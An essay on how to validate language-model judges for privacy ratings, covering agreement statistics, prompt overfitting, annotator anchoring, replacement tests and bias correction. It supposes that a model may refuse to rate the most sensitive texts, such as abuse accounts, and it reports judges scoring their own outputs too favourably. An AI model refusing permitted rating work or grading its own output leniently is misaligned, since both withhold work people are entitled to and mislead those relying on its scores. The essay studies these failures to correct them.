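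In *Reliability without Validity*, raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement but a kappa of 0.511. Chance explains only a small part of this gap, although the paper attributes the gap to it. With three equally common labels (first answer better, second better, tie), chance agreement is one third, and correcting 84.9% for it gives 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If so, agreement over all the pairs was only about 67%, and leaving out ties inflated the judges' scores more than ignoring chance did.

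Telling a judge to ignore an irrelevant feature can remove a bias, but it can also make the judge worse at recognizing the better answer. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that preferred answers with citations even when the citations added nothing. They built 100 pairs in which the answer without citations had more complete reasoning. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer every time. With the strictest of five prompts, its preference for citations disappeared, but it picked the better answer only 2% of the time and called nearly all the other pairs ties.

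The strictest prompt was a stress test that told judges to call a tie whenever both final answers were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already fallen to 71.5% under a milder prompt. A judge that always answers "tie" is perfectly consistent and has no position bias, so testing for consistency and position bias would not expose it. Anyone who adds a tie instruction to a privacy prompt should check that the rater still separates texts that people consider clearly different.

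### Choosing the prompt on the test texts

Researchers usually try several prompts and keep the one whose scores best match the human ratings. If they then report that prompt's ρ on the same texts, it will be too high on average, because the prompt came out best partly by happening to suit those texts.

Suppose every prompt has a true ρ of 0.60. The table shows the ρ that researchers should expect to observe for the prompt that performs best in their sample. It assumes that the prompts share half of the chance variation, because they score the same texts.

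| Prompts tried | Best ρ with 50 texts | Best ρ with 200 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With 50 texts, trying ten prompts and reporting the best one raises the expected correlation by 0.10 without improving the rater. Five models with four prompts each already make 20 combinations. Choosing a cutoff on the test texts inflates the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions in the same way. When the prompts differ in quality, part of the best prompt's lead is real, but you can't tell how much from the same texts.

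The remedy is to test the final choice on held-out texts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a judge's prompt on 540 labelled items using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, then tested it on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while that of another model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71. The researchers suspected that the prompt had overfitted the tuning items, and they made Kimi their main judge.

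Small development sets can also hide real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but on 120 held-out examples their accuracy differed by 8.34 percentage points, or ten examples.

*SPEAR* (2026), which presents a method for improving prompts automatically, used the same half of one benchmark to guide the search and to report the result, so the reported figure is likely to be too high. The paper states this reuse openly and follows the convention of an earlier paper.

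*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends three stages: explore, select and evaluate. The reported agreement should exclude labelled texts that researchers used to improve or select the prompt, as well as texts whose human ratings appear in it as examples.

Held-out texts help only if there are enough of them. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tuned its judge on 20 samples and tested it on ten, where a measure of agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Ten samples can't establish an improvement that small. A ρ of 0.70 on ten texts, for instance, has a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.93.

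### Rating its own output

Privacy researchers often use a model to rate text that a model wrote, such as an assistant's reply or an anonymised post. If the same model wrote and rated the text, it may rate the text too favourably. High scores alone don't prove this, because the model may write better than other models.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate the two explanations. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine then scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained annotators also rated each answer. A regression predicted each judge's score from:

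- the average human score, with a separate slope for each judge
- the judge's general leniency
- the quality that it was scoring
- whether the judge had written the answer itself
- whether another model from its family had written it

The judge's self-bias is the regression coefficient for its own answers, which measures how much higher it scores them than other models' answers of the same quality. In the paper's example, a judge gives an answer of quality 0.5 a score of 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it, so its self-bias is 0.25.

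The real biases were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own more harshly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-bias was around 0.02, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. That is small, but comparable to the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which of them scores higher.

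The human scores are a weak point because agreement among the annotators was low (average α of 0.28). If their ratings miss real differences in quality, those differences can appear as self-bias in the regression. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found similar biases when they replaced the human scores with those of judges from other model families. The judgments date from November 2024, so they are poor evidence of how large the bias is in current models.

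Self-bias distorts some results more than others. In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote all 90 responses and was also one of the judges. If it favored every response by the same amount, that would not change ρ, so such a bias can't explain GPT-5's ρ of 0.68. But it would make the responses look more respectful of privacy than people consider them to be.

Comparisons between tools are more vulnerable to a model's bias toward its own rewriting. Suppose people give texts from anonymisation tool A an average privacy risk score of 2.1 and texts from tool B an average of 2.0. If the rater is the model inside tool A and scores its own rewriting 0.2 too low, tool A gets 1.9 and wrongly appears safer than tool B.

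A rater can also miss the same risks as the model that wrote the text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that a judge may pass errors that every model in its family misses. For example, a model that doesn't treat a rare job title as identifying would leave it in when anonymising a post, then rate the result as harmless. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting an average bias when human scores are available, but that wouldn't fix this problem. Combining judges from several families, which they advise for studies without human scores, might fix it.

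### Annotators who are not independent

Comparing a model's ratings with people's tests the model only if the people form their own opinions. Annotators may not do this if they are shown the model's scores and asked to correct any mistakes, though that looks like less work than rating from scratch.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers matched excerpts from community conversations to a list of themes. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw a language model's labels as plain text, as text marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the answer form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

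The workers readily adopted the suggestions, which changed the mix of labels. When the researchers used these labels as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose significantly, even though the models' own labels had not changed. The usual warning signs were absent. Workers with suggestions spent no less time on each excerpt and failed the comprehension checks about as often as the others, and most groups reported more confidence in their answers.

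Showing annotators the model's scores could greatly increase their agreement with it. Suppose annotators who work alone match the model's privacy ratings on 50% of texts. If seeing its scores leads them to adopt its rating on 40% of the remaining texts, agreement rises to 70%.

Authors who act as annotators can introduce a subtler bias. They know which result they hope for and often wrote the prompt, so they may read its definitions differently from outsiders. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* used its authors as annotators, but they labelled without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models. This prevented them from copying the judge, but it can't show whether outsiders would have understood the task the same way.

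Researchers can also adapt the rubric to the model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that HealthBench, a medical benchmark, refined its criteria for its grader. Clarifying a vague criterion is reasonable, but if a privacy team drops every criterion its model gets wrong, agreement will rise while the scores cover less of what people mean by privacy.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) avoided most of these problems in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, a study of whether an AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations leads people to reveal more about themselves. They used one model judge to determine whether a simulated user's message stated or confirmed a personal attribute, such as age or income, and another to determine whether the message made the attribute easier to infer. They used a third judge, the evaluator, to rate the assistant's responses.

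Eight research assistants who had not designed the prompts or analysed the results provided the human labels. Two people labelled each item independently, and a third settled disagreements about the judges' yes-or-no decisions. The labellers never saw the model's output or which version of the assistant an item came from. The researchers finalised the prompts using separate user profiles before anyone opened the test items.

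| Model rater | Items | Agreement with people | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of stated attributes | 200 | 92% (κ 0.84) | Not reported |
| Judge of inferable attributes | 200 | 88% (κ 0.76) | Not reported |
| Evaluator, helpfulness | 300 | ρ 0.67 | α 0.69 |
| Evaluator, coherence | 300 | ρ 0.64 | α 0.66 |

The kappas follow from the percentages because each judge had answered yes to exactly half of its sample, which makes chance agreement 50%.

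The annotators used the definitions from the prompts word for word, so the results show that the judges apply those definitions much as people do, but not that the definitions match what users consider private. Claude Sonnet 5 also both played the users and judged their messages. Kaneko and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Mistral Small 4 in all of these roles and again found that memory increased what the records revealed. A quirk of one model is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Mistral also judged its own writing.

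### Weak reporting

Many papers report that a correlation is statistically significant, which usually means that a result this strong would be rare if the true correlation were zero. This is a very low standard, since any ρ above about 0.20 has a p-value below 0.05 with 100 texts, and 0.06 is enough with 1,000. In one test in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, all 15 combinations of judge and criterion beat all 500 random shuffles, yet the judges agreed with people less than with one another. A confidence interval and a comparison with a simple baseline, such as the average rating for each source, are both more informative.

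Papers should also report missed disclosures and false alarms separately, because a balanced sample can make misses look rarer than they will be in use. In the study by Kaneko and colleagues, the judge of stated attributes disagreed with people on 16 of 200 items. Suppose eight of these were missed disclosures among the 100 items it hadn't flagged, and the other eight were false alarms among the 100 it had. If it flags 2% of cases in normal use, out of 10,000 cases it would correctly flag 184 disclosures and miss 784. If all 16 errors were false alarms, it would miss almost none. Kaneko and colleagues rightly say that their figures describe only the balanced sample, but they don't report the two kinds of error separately.

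A model rater can also look better than it is when only its most favourable result is reported. The highest of the 13 correlations in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, 0.94, comes from a study whose rubric had five qualities, and it applies to only one of them. Another study in the review found that a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easiest when the experts disagree. In a third study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on medical concepts in their original form but 0.24 after the researchers altered them.

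Readers also need to know exactly which version of the model the researchers tested. *Reliability without Validity* warns that companies sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, so a result from March may not describe the model available under the same name in June. Zhao and colleagues record the date of each call and any version number the provider returns, but they could not get an exact version for every model. A team that keeps its texts and human ratings can repeat the validation whenever it suspects the model has changed.

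The examples in a rater's prompt can also skew its ratings. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judged whether answers to questions about videos were correct. When most of the examples in its prompt were correct answers, it accepted far more answers, which raised the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 percentage points without improving its agreement with people. Examples that were mostly wrong answers had no comparable effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples, trying at least four different sets, and reporting the average and spread of the results. A privacy rater whose examples are mostly harmless texts might have a similar problem, though nobody seems to have tested this.

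Finally, researchers sometimes drop outputs that contain no usable score. This does little harm if the failures are random and other runs of the same text remain. But a model may refuse to discuss the texts that matter most, such as accounts of abuse. Suppose a sample contains 20 extremely private texts, and the model refuses to rate 12 of them and recognises seven of the other eight. If the refusals are dropped, the model appears to find 88% of the private texts (seven of eight), when it found only 35% (seven of 20). Papers should report the number of failures at each level of the human ratings.

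### When kappa misleads

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates, so Zhao and colleagues don't report it. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of answers that were supposed to be equivalent. They agreed on 92% of the pairs, and both called 183 of the 200 equivalent. Kappa would be only about 0.07 to 0.10, because annotators who each call almost every pair equivalent would agree on about 91% of the pairs by chance.

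Zhao and colleagues instead report Gwet's AC1 (0.918) and a measure that treats chance agreement as 50% (0.84). This is reasonable because they wanted to show that nearly all the pairs were equivalent.

The low kappa is still informative, because it reflects how rarely the annotators agreed on which pairs were not equivalent. They agreed on only one such pair and disagreed on 16 others. One dominant label does not always produce a low kappa. On another set of 100 pairs, both annotators gave the dominant label to the same 91 pairs and agreed on the other nine, so kappa would be 1.00.

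A privacy rater has to find rare private texts, and the alternatives to kappa can score it far too high when it misses them. The model in the earlier example that rated all 20 texts harmless had a kappa of 0, but the measure that assumes 50% chance agreement would give it 0.80 and Gwet's AC1 would give it 0.89.

Kappa is uninformative when every item has the same correct label. The standard way of loading the RewardBench benchmark puts every correct answer first, so kappa is 0 for every judge, while a judge that always picks the first answer has perfect raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* randomised the order and reported kappas from 0.62 to 0.90 on the same benchmark. Similarly, if a sample contains no private texts, no coefficient can show whether a rater would recognise one.

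## When can model scores replace human ratings?

Even after a sound validation study, a team can't use a fixed value of ρ to decide whether a model's scores should replace human ratings, because the highest ρ a model can reach depends on the panel's size and how much its members agree. If people agree as little as they did in the survey by Meisenbacher and colleagues, even a perfect model would miss a threshold of 0.80 with a panel of two, while a clearly imperfect one would meet it with a panel of 55.

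The ρ required also depends on how the scores will be used. A ρ of 0.75 may be enough for deciding which documents to read first, because even a rough order moves most of the private texts towards the top. It is poor evidence for a removal rule, since even the model with a perfect ρ in the eight-text example removed two texts by mistake.

Researchers have developed two alternatives to a fixed threshold. One is to test whether the model rates as well as the person it would replace. The other is to keep collecting some human ratings and use them to correct the model's scores.

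### Is the model as good as one more person?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from the practical alternative to using a model, which is to hire another annotator. Their test accepts a model if it represents the rest of the panel about as well as a member of the panel does. It has six steps:

1. Leave one person out of the panel.
2. For each text, measure how far that person's rating is from the other people's ratings, and how far the model's score is from those same ratings.
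3. Calculate the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Test whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every member of the panel, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the people.

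Step 2 uses the ordinal scores. For ratings from 1 to 5, a rating's distance is the square root of its average squared difference from the other people's ratings. Suppose three people rate a text 2, 3 and 5, and the model rates it 3. Measured against the ratings of 3 and 5, the model's distance is about 1.41, and the distance for the person who gave a 2 is about 2.24.

| Person left out | Other ratings | Person's distance | Model's distance | Closer |
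|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose 2 | 3 and 5 | 2.24 | 1.41 | Model |
| Chose 3 | 2 and 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| Chose 5 | 2 and 3 | 2.55 | 0.71 | Model |

This distance treats the steps on the scale as equal and penalises a model that scores every text too high. For studies that need only the order of the texts, Calderon and colleagues suggest converting each rater's scores to ranks and running the same test on the ranks.

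The allowance, ε, reflects that people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, with smaller values when the annotators agree poorly with each other. The choice can decide the result, since nearly every model in their data failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3.

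Suppose a model is exactly as good as each of three people. Over 100 texts, the model is closer on 30, the person is closer on 30, and they tie on 40. With an ε of 0.2, the model passes (p = 0.006). With an ε of 0.1, it fails (p = 0.10) and would need about 230 texts with the same proportions to pass. Failing the test may therefore mean only that the study was too small. A team should choose ε before it sees any results. Missing someone's medical history can do a lot of harm, which is a reason to choose a small ε for privacy ratings even when the annotators are expensive experts.

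Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models on ten datasets, none of them about privacy. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. Results often differed between qualities rated in the same material. For example, when rating photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape. Those models are now old, but the finding is a good reason to test sensitivity and identifiability separately.

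When most texts are harmless, as they are in privacy rating, the test can pass a model that finds no private texts. Suppose everyone on a panel agrees that 90 of 100 texts are harmless and ten are private, and a model rates all 100 as harmless. The model ties with each person on 90 texts and loses on ten, so its share is 90% and the person's is 100%. With an ε of 0.2, the model passes. Similarly, on a set of machine-written summaries, a small Mistral model had a correlation of only 0.12 with people but the highest average share of any model, largely because people gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency and Mistral did much the same.

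Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives rare labels more weight, so that each label counts equally. In the privacy example, the model's share would then fall to 50%, and the model would fail. This version is the better choice for testing a privacy rater on a skewed sample.

They also recommend at least three annotators. With only two, the rest of the panel is one person, whose habits strongly affect the result.

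### A test for panels that share few texts

The Alternative Annotator Test works best when the same few people rate all the texts. In the survey by Meisenbacher and colleagues, each participant rated only 20 of the 250 texts. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least 30 texts per person, and hundreds of separate tests on 20 texts each would have little statistical power.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test, AltRA-Test, never uses information about who gave which rating. It measures whether people's agreement falls when a model replaces one of them:

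1. Draw as many texts as the dataset contains, with replacement.
2. Draw three human ratings for each text and calculate Krippendorff's α over all the texts.
3. Replace one of the three ratings for each text with the model's and calculate α again.
4. Subtract the α for people alone from the α with the model, then add a margin.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

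The margin is 10% of the disagreement among people:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − α among people)

If α among people is 0.39, the margin is 0.061, so α may fall to about 0.33. The margin is wider for subjective tasks, where people disagree more. It shrinks if the draws include more than three ratings per text, because replacing one of ten people changes α less than replacing one of three.

AltRA-Test handles ordinal scores by using the ordinal version of α. Since α compares labels, it makes sense to round a model's average over several runs to a whole rating before computing α. A model that is consistently too strict or too lenient could fail AltRA-Test and still rank texts well.

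This test requires at least three human ratings per text. The study by Zhu and colleagues doesn't qualify because it used only two annotators, however well their ratings matched the model's. The large survey qualifies with about 55 ratings per text, as does the study by Wu and colleagues with at least five per response, although its 90 responses are slightly fewer than Omar and colleagues recommend.

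The published figures allow a rough estimate of how Mistral Large 3 would do on the survey's texts. With two ratings from people and one from the model, two of the three pairs of ratings include the model. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, the new α is roughly the average over these pairs. Mistral's average α with individual participants was 0.502, and α among all participants was 0.39, so the new α would be (0.39 + 2 × 0.502)/3, or 0.46, which is higher than for people alone. If agreement among people is closer to the 0.54 found for pairs of participants, α would fall from 0.54 to 0.51, a drop within the margin of 0.046. Mistral would probably pass, but we would need to run the test on the published ratings to know whether 250 texts are enough to be confident of that.

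### How often do models pass?

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%) when prompted to reason before answering, and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. The higher figure is probably somewhat inflated, because Omar and colleagues chose the best prompts using the same items they report results on.

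Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed when guessing the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating hate speech, the persuasiveness of arguments or the intensity of loneliness. The loneliness result is a reason for caution in privacy research, which uses similar personal texts. Three people agreed almost perfectly on those ratings (α = 0.90), but replacing one of them with a model reduced α to between 0.18 and 0.61, depending on the model. Even the most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed on loneliness, although it passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. A model's success on other tasks is therefore weak evidence that it can rate privacy.

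Two checks against known correct labels give reason to trust the test. In simulations with 200 items, it accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. On one real dataset, of simple photographs, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

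About 100 items are often enough to test whether a model's scores can replace human ratings. Among models that passed with 300 items, the typical model needed about 111. In the simulations, 88% of the better models passed with 100 items, so about one in eight still failed.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when α among people is below 0.2. If people's ratings are almost random, replacing one of them with a random number does not lower agreement, and the margin is widest. In the simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when α was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when α was below 0.05. Both of the larger privacy panels are well above the recommended minimum.

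AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases on datasets that suited both, and neither was consistently stricter. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test accepted nine models and the Alternative Annotator Test accepted none. On one about the safety of chatbot conversations, AltRA-Test accepted four and the Alternative Annotator Test accepted nine. A team that ran both could often justify the model it already wanted to use by reporting only the favourable result, so teams should name their test in advance.

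### Why a model that passes can still give wrong averages

Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can confidently rely on a model's annotations once the model passes their test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) argues that nobody should run statistical tests on uncorrected model scores, however well the model agrees with people.

Arawjo's main example uses 860 essays on four topics by American students who were learning English. Six language models scored the essays, and their averaged scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with two trained raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. In a standard test, the model scores for essay quality differed highly significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). But the trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores did not differ significantly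 (p = 0.47). The models had rated essays on one topic about 0.15 points too high and those on another about 0.06 points too low.

Arawjo and Calderon and colleagues disagree less than it seems, because they are concerned with different errors. A replacement test measures how close a model's scores are to people's on individual texts. A bias of 0.15 points hardly affects the result, since people often differ from one another by a point or more. But averaging hundreds of scores removes most of the random error and none of the bias, so the bias can look like a real finding. The same would happen if one slightly biased person rated every text.

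In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, false findings were, surprisingly, most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is partly because a rater with a small bias and little random error agrees closely with people, while the low random error makes it easier for the bias to reach statistical significance.

Model scores can mislead privacy researchers who compare anonymisation tools. If a model underestimates the privacy risk in texts with many blacked-out words, a tool that blacks out words will appear safer than one that substitutes invented names. A high ρ between model and human ratings on ordinary texts can't rule out this error.

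### Correcting the model with some human ratings

After validating the model, researchers can also use the human ratings to estimate its bias and subtract it. For example, if a model rates the privacy risk of 1,000 forum posts and people rate a random 100 of them, the estimated bias is the model's average rating on those 100 posts minus the human average. Researchers can then subtract that difference from the model's average for all 1,000 posts.

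| | All 1,000 posts | The 100 posts that people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Model's mean | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| People's mean | Unknown | 2.45 |

On the 100 posts, the model's ratings are 0.30 too high on average. Subtracting 0.30 from its mean for all the posts gives a corrected mean of 2.50:

corrected mean = model's mean for all texts + average of (human rating − model rating) on the checked texts

The table below shows what this achieves, assuming that both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.80.

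| Method | Estimated mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model ratings alone | 2.80 | 2.73 to 2.87 |
| Human ratings alone | 2.45 | 2.21 to 2.69 |
| Model ratings, corrected | 2.50 | 2.34 to 2.66 |

The model's ratings alone give the narrowest interval, but the model's bias shifts it away from the true value. The interval from human ratings alone is valid but wide. The correction uses both, and its interval accounts for uncertainty about the size of the bias. It requires a random sample of posts, because the bias might be unusually large or small on hand-picked ones.

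Statisticians call one family of such methods prediction-powered inference. Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, applies it to averages and to nine common statistical tests. It also adjusts how much influence the model has:

corrected mean = people's mean + weight × (model's mean for all texts − model's mean for the checked texts)

A weight of 1 gives 2.50, the same as the simple correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's ratings and gives 2.45. The best weight in this example is 0.8, which gives 2.49. If the model's ratings are almost unrelated to people's, the weight should be close to zero, so a poor model does little harm to the estimate.

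For the essays, the corrected test found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of 30 essays per topic. The corrected test found a significant difference in 5% of the samples, about the rate that researchers accept when no difference exists.

A correction can't fix errors in the human ratings. If the people who rate the sample all ignore indirect identifiers, the corrected mean will also leave out the risk those identifiers pose.

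### How many human ratings does a correction need?

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) addresses this problem before the study begins, with a two-stage design in which a model rates every text and people then rate a random subset. The researchers set each text's chance of selection, so they know it exactly, and the corrected average is therefore valid even if the model predicts human ratings badly. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it remains valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right.

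The number of human ratings depends on R², the squared correlation between the model's ratings and people's. Suppose a team wants the precision that n* human ratings would give, and the model rates N texts. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of texts that people need to rate:

human ratings needed = n* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N)

This table shows the result for a team that wants the precision of 200 human ratings.

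| Correlation | R² | Human ratings needed if the model rates 1,000 texts | Human ratings needed if the model rates 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 167 | 161 |
| 0.63 | 0.4 | 131 | 121 |
| 0.84 | 0.7 | 70 | 61 |

Collecting ten times as many model ratings only slightly reduces the number of human ratings needed. That number never falls below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in the last row, so improving the model helps more than running it on more texts. If the correlation of 0.68 between GPT-5 and the participants in the study by Wu and colleagues held for a single question, people would have to rate 119 of 1,000 responses instead of 200.

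If the model works better on some kinds of text than on others, the team can save a few more human ratings by having people rate more of the kinds it rates badly. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where R² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The design with the fewest ratings has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take 101. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons is 12.9%, so a small privacy team may prefer the simpler design.

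Kim points out that even a modest correlation reduces the number of human ratings needed, while Arawjo advises against using a model whose R² is below 0.2. At an R² of 0.2, the formula predicts a useful gain, with 100 human ratings and 1,000 model ratings together worth about 122 human ratings. But it assumes the researchers know how best to use the model's ratings, which they have to estimate from a limited sample. In the worst case Arawjo simulated at this R², the gain averaged only 6%, which hardly justifies the effort. Arawjo recommends an R² of at least 0.4, at which adding the model's ratings was typically equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human ratings.

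These thresholds show whether a model is worth using alongside human raters, not whether it can replace them. By this standard, most models in the study by Wu and colleagues were of limited use. On the privacy questions, GPT-5's squared correlation was 0.46, but Llama-3.3's was 0.07 and Mistral's was close to zero. On helpfulness, even GPT-5's was only 0.12. When applying these thresholds, researchers shouldn't correct the correlation upwards for a small panel, because the gain from using the model depends on how well it predicts the ratings they collect.

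Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human-rated texts for each condition in a study, and evalstats does not calculate a correction with fewer than 15. Even 30 may be too few when private texts are rare, because the sample might contain only harmless texts. If the model rates them all correctly, the estimated bias is zero and the corrected interval is far too narrow. As a cautious remedy for perfect agreement, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition, one that the model rates slightly too high and one slightly too low.

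### A protocol for a privacy study

The right check depends on what the scores are for, but some preparation is the same for every use:

1. Decide whether the scores should measure sensitivity, identifiability or fit with a setting, and write the instructions for people and the model accordingly.
2. Choose the model, prompt and any cutoff using texts that won't appear in the final test.
3. Have at least three people, and preferably five or more, rate each test text without seeing the model's scores.
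4. Keep every individual rating and report α among the people. If it is below 0.2, improve the instructions before testing a model.

When model scores are used to rank texts, such as to choose which documents to read first, the relevant measure is ρ within each source, reported with a 95% interval. Five people could rate 50 texts from each of four sources. At the 15 pence per rating that Meisenbacher and colleagues paid, the 1,000 ratings would cost £150. If ρ were 0.70 in every source, the interval would be 0.50 to 0.83 for one source and 0.61 to 0.77 for the average of all four.

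A fair comparison between the model and a human annotator correlates each one's ratings with the mean of the rest of the panel. If the model does about as well as a typical annotator within each source, its scores can replace human ratings for ranking. If it does well only when the sources are pooled, a simple rule based on the source might work as well.

If a team plans to use model scores to warn users or remove texts above a threshold, it needs to decide beforehand how many missed private texts and false alarms are acceptable, then count both at that exact threshold. A model that catches all 30 private texts in a test could still miss nearly 10% of such texts in general. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 5%, the team needs at least 59 private texts and no misses. Finding that many may require oversampling and weighting.

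A team estimating an average, such as the mean privacy of a dataset, needs to measure the model's bias on a random sample and correct for it every time, even if the model has passed a replacement test. Having many different people rate one text each is more efficient here than having five people rate the same text, because their personal habits cancel out in the overall average. This is an exception to the third step above, and the team will also need a smaller set of texts with several ratings each to calculate α. Comparing anonymisation tools requires human ratings of a random sample of each tool's output, using the same original texts for every tool. The results should include R² and the corrected difference between the tools with its interval.

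A leak rate is also an average, so benchmarks can use the same correction. The *PersistBench* judge, for example, seems to overstate leak rates by about 10 percentage points. But with only 52 checked responses, the 95% interval for this bias runs from 3 points too low to 22 points too high. Correcting the benchmark's results precisely would require several hundred human labels.

A good match with the average person isn't enough if the scores should reflect the preferences of individual users. The closest practical check is to run AltRA-Test separately for each group of people, using only that group's ratings. Omar and colleagues did this for chatbot safety ratings, using 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Of the four models that passed with the whole panel, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and one also failed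 in two other groups.

All of these failures were narrow, and some failures are likely by chance when a team tests many groups. A model with a 90% chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups would pass in all of them only 25% of the time. A team should therefore test a few groups chosen in advance. It needs about 100 texts with at least three ratings from each group, which the privacy survey can provide for Europeans and Africans but not for South Americans.

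Age and nationality may not be the most useful ways to group people, since most of the disagreement in the survey was among people of the same age and from the same continent. Grouping people by how concerned they are about privacy is more promising, because the models that Flemings and Annavaram tested were worst at predicting the answers of the most concerned people. Even a model that passes validation among highly concerned users matches only what those users have in common, so a writing assistant should let each user change the level of risk at which it warns them.
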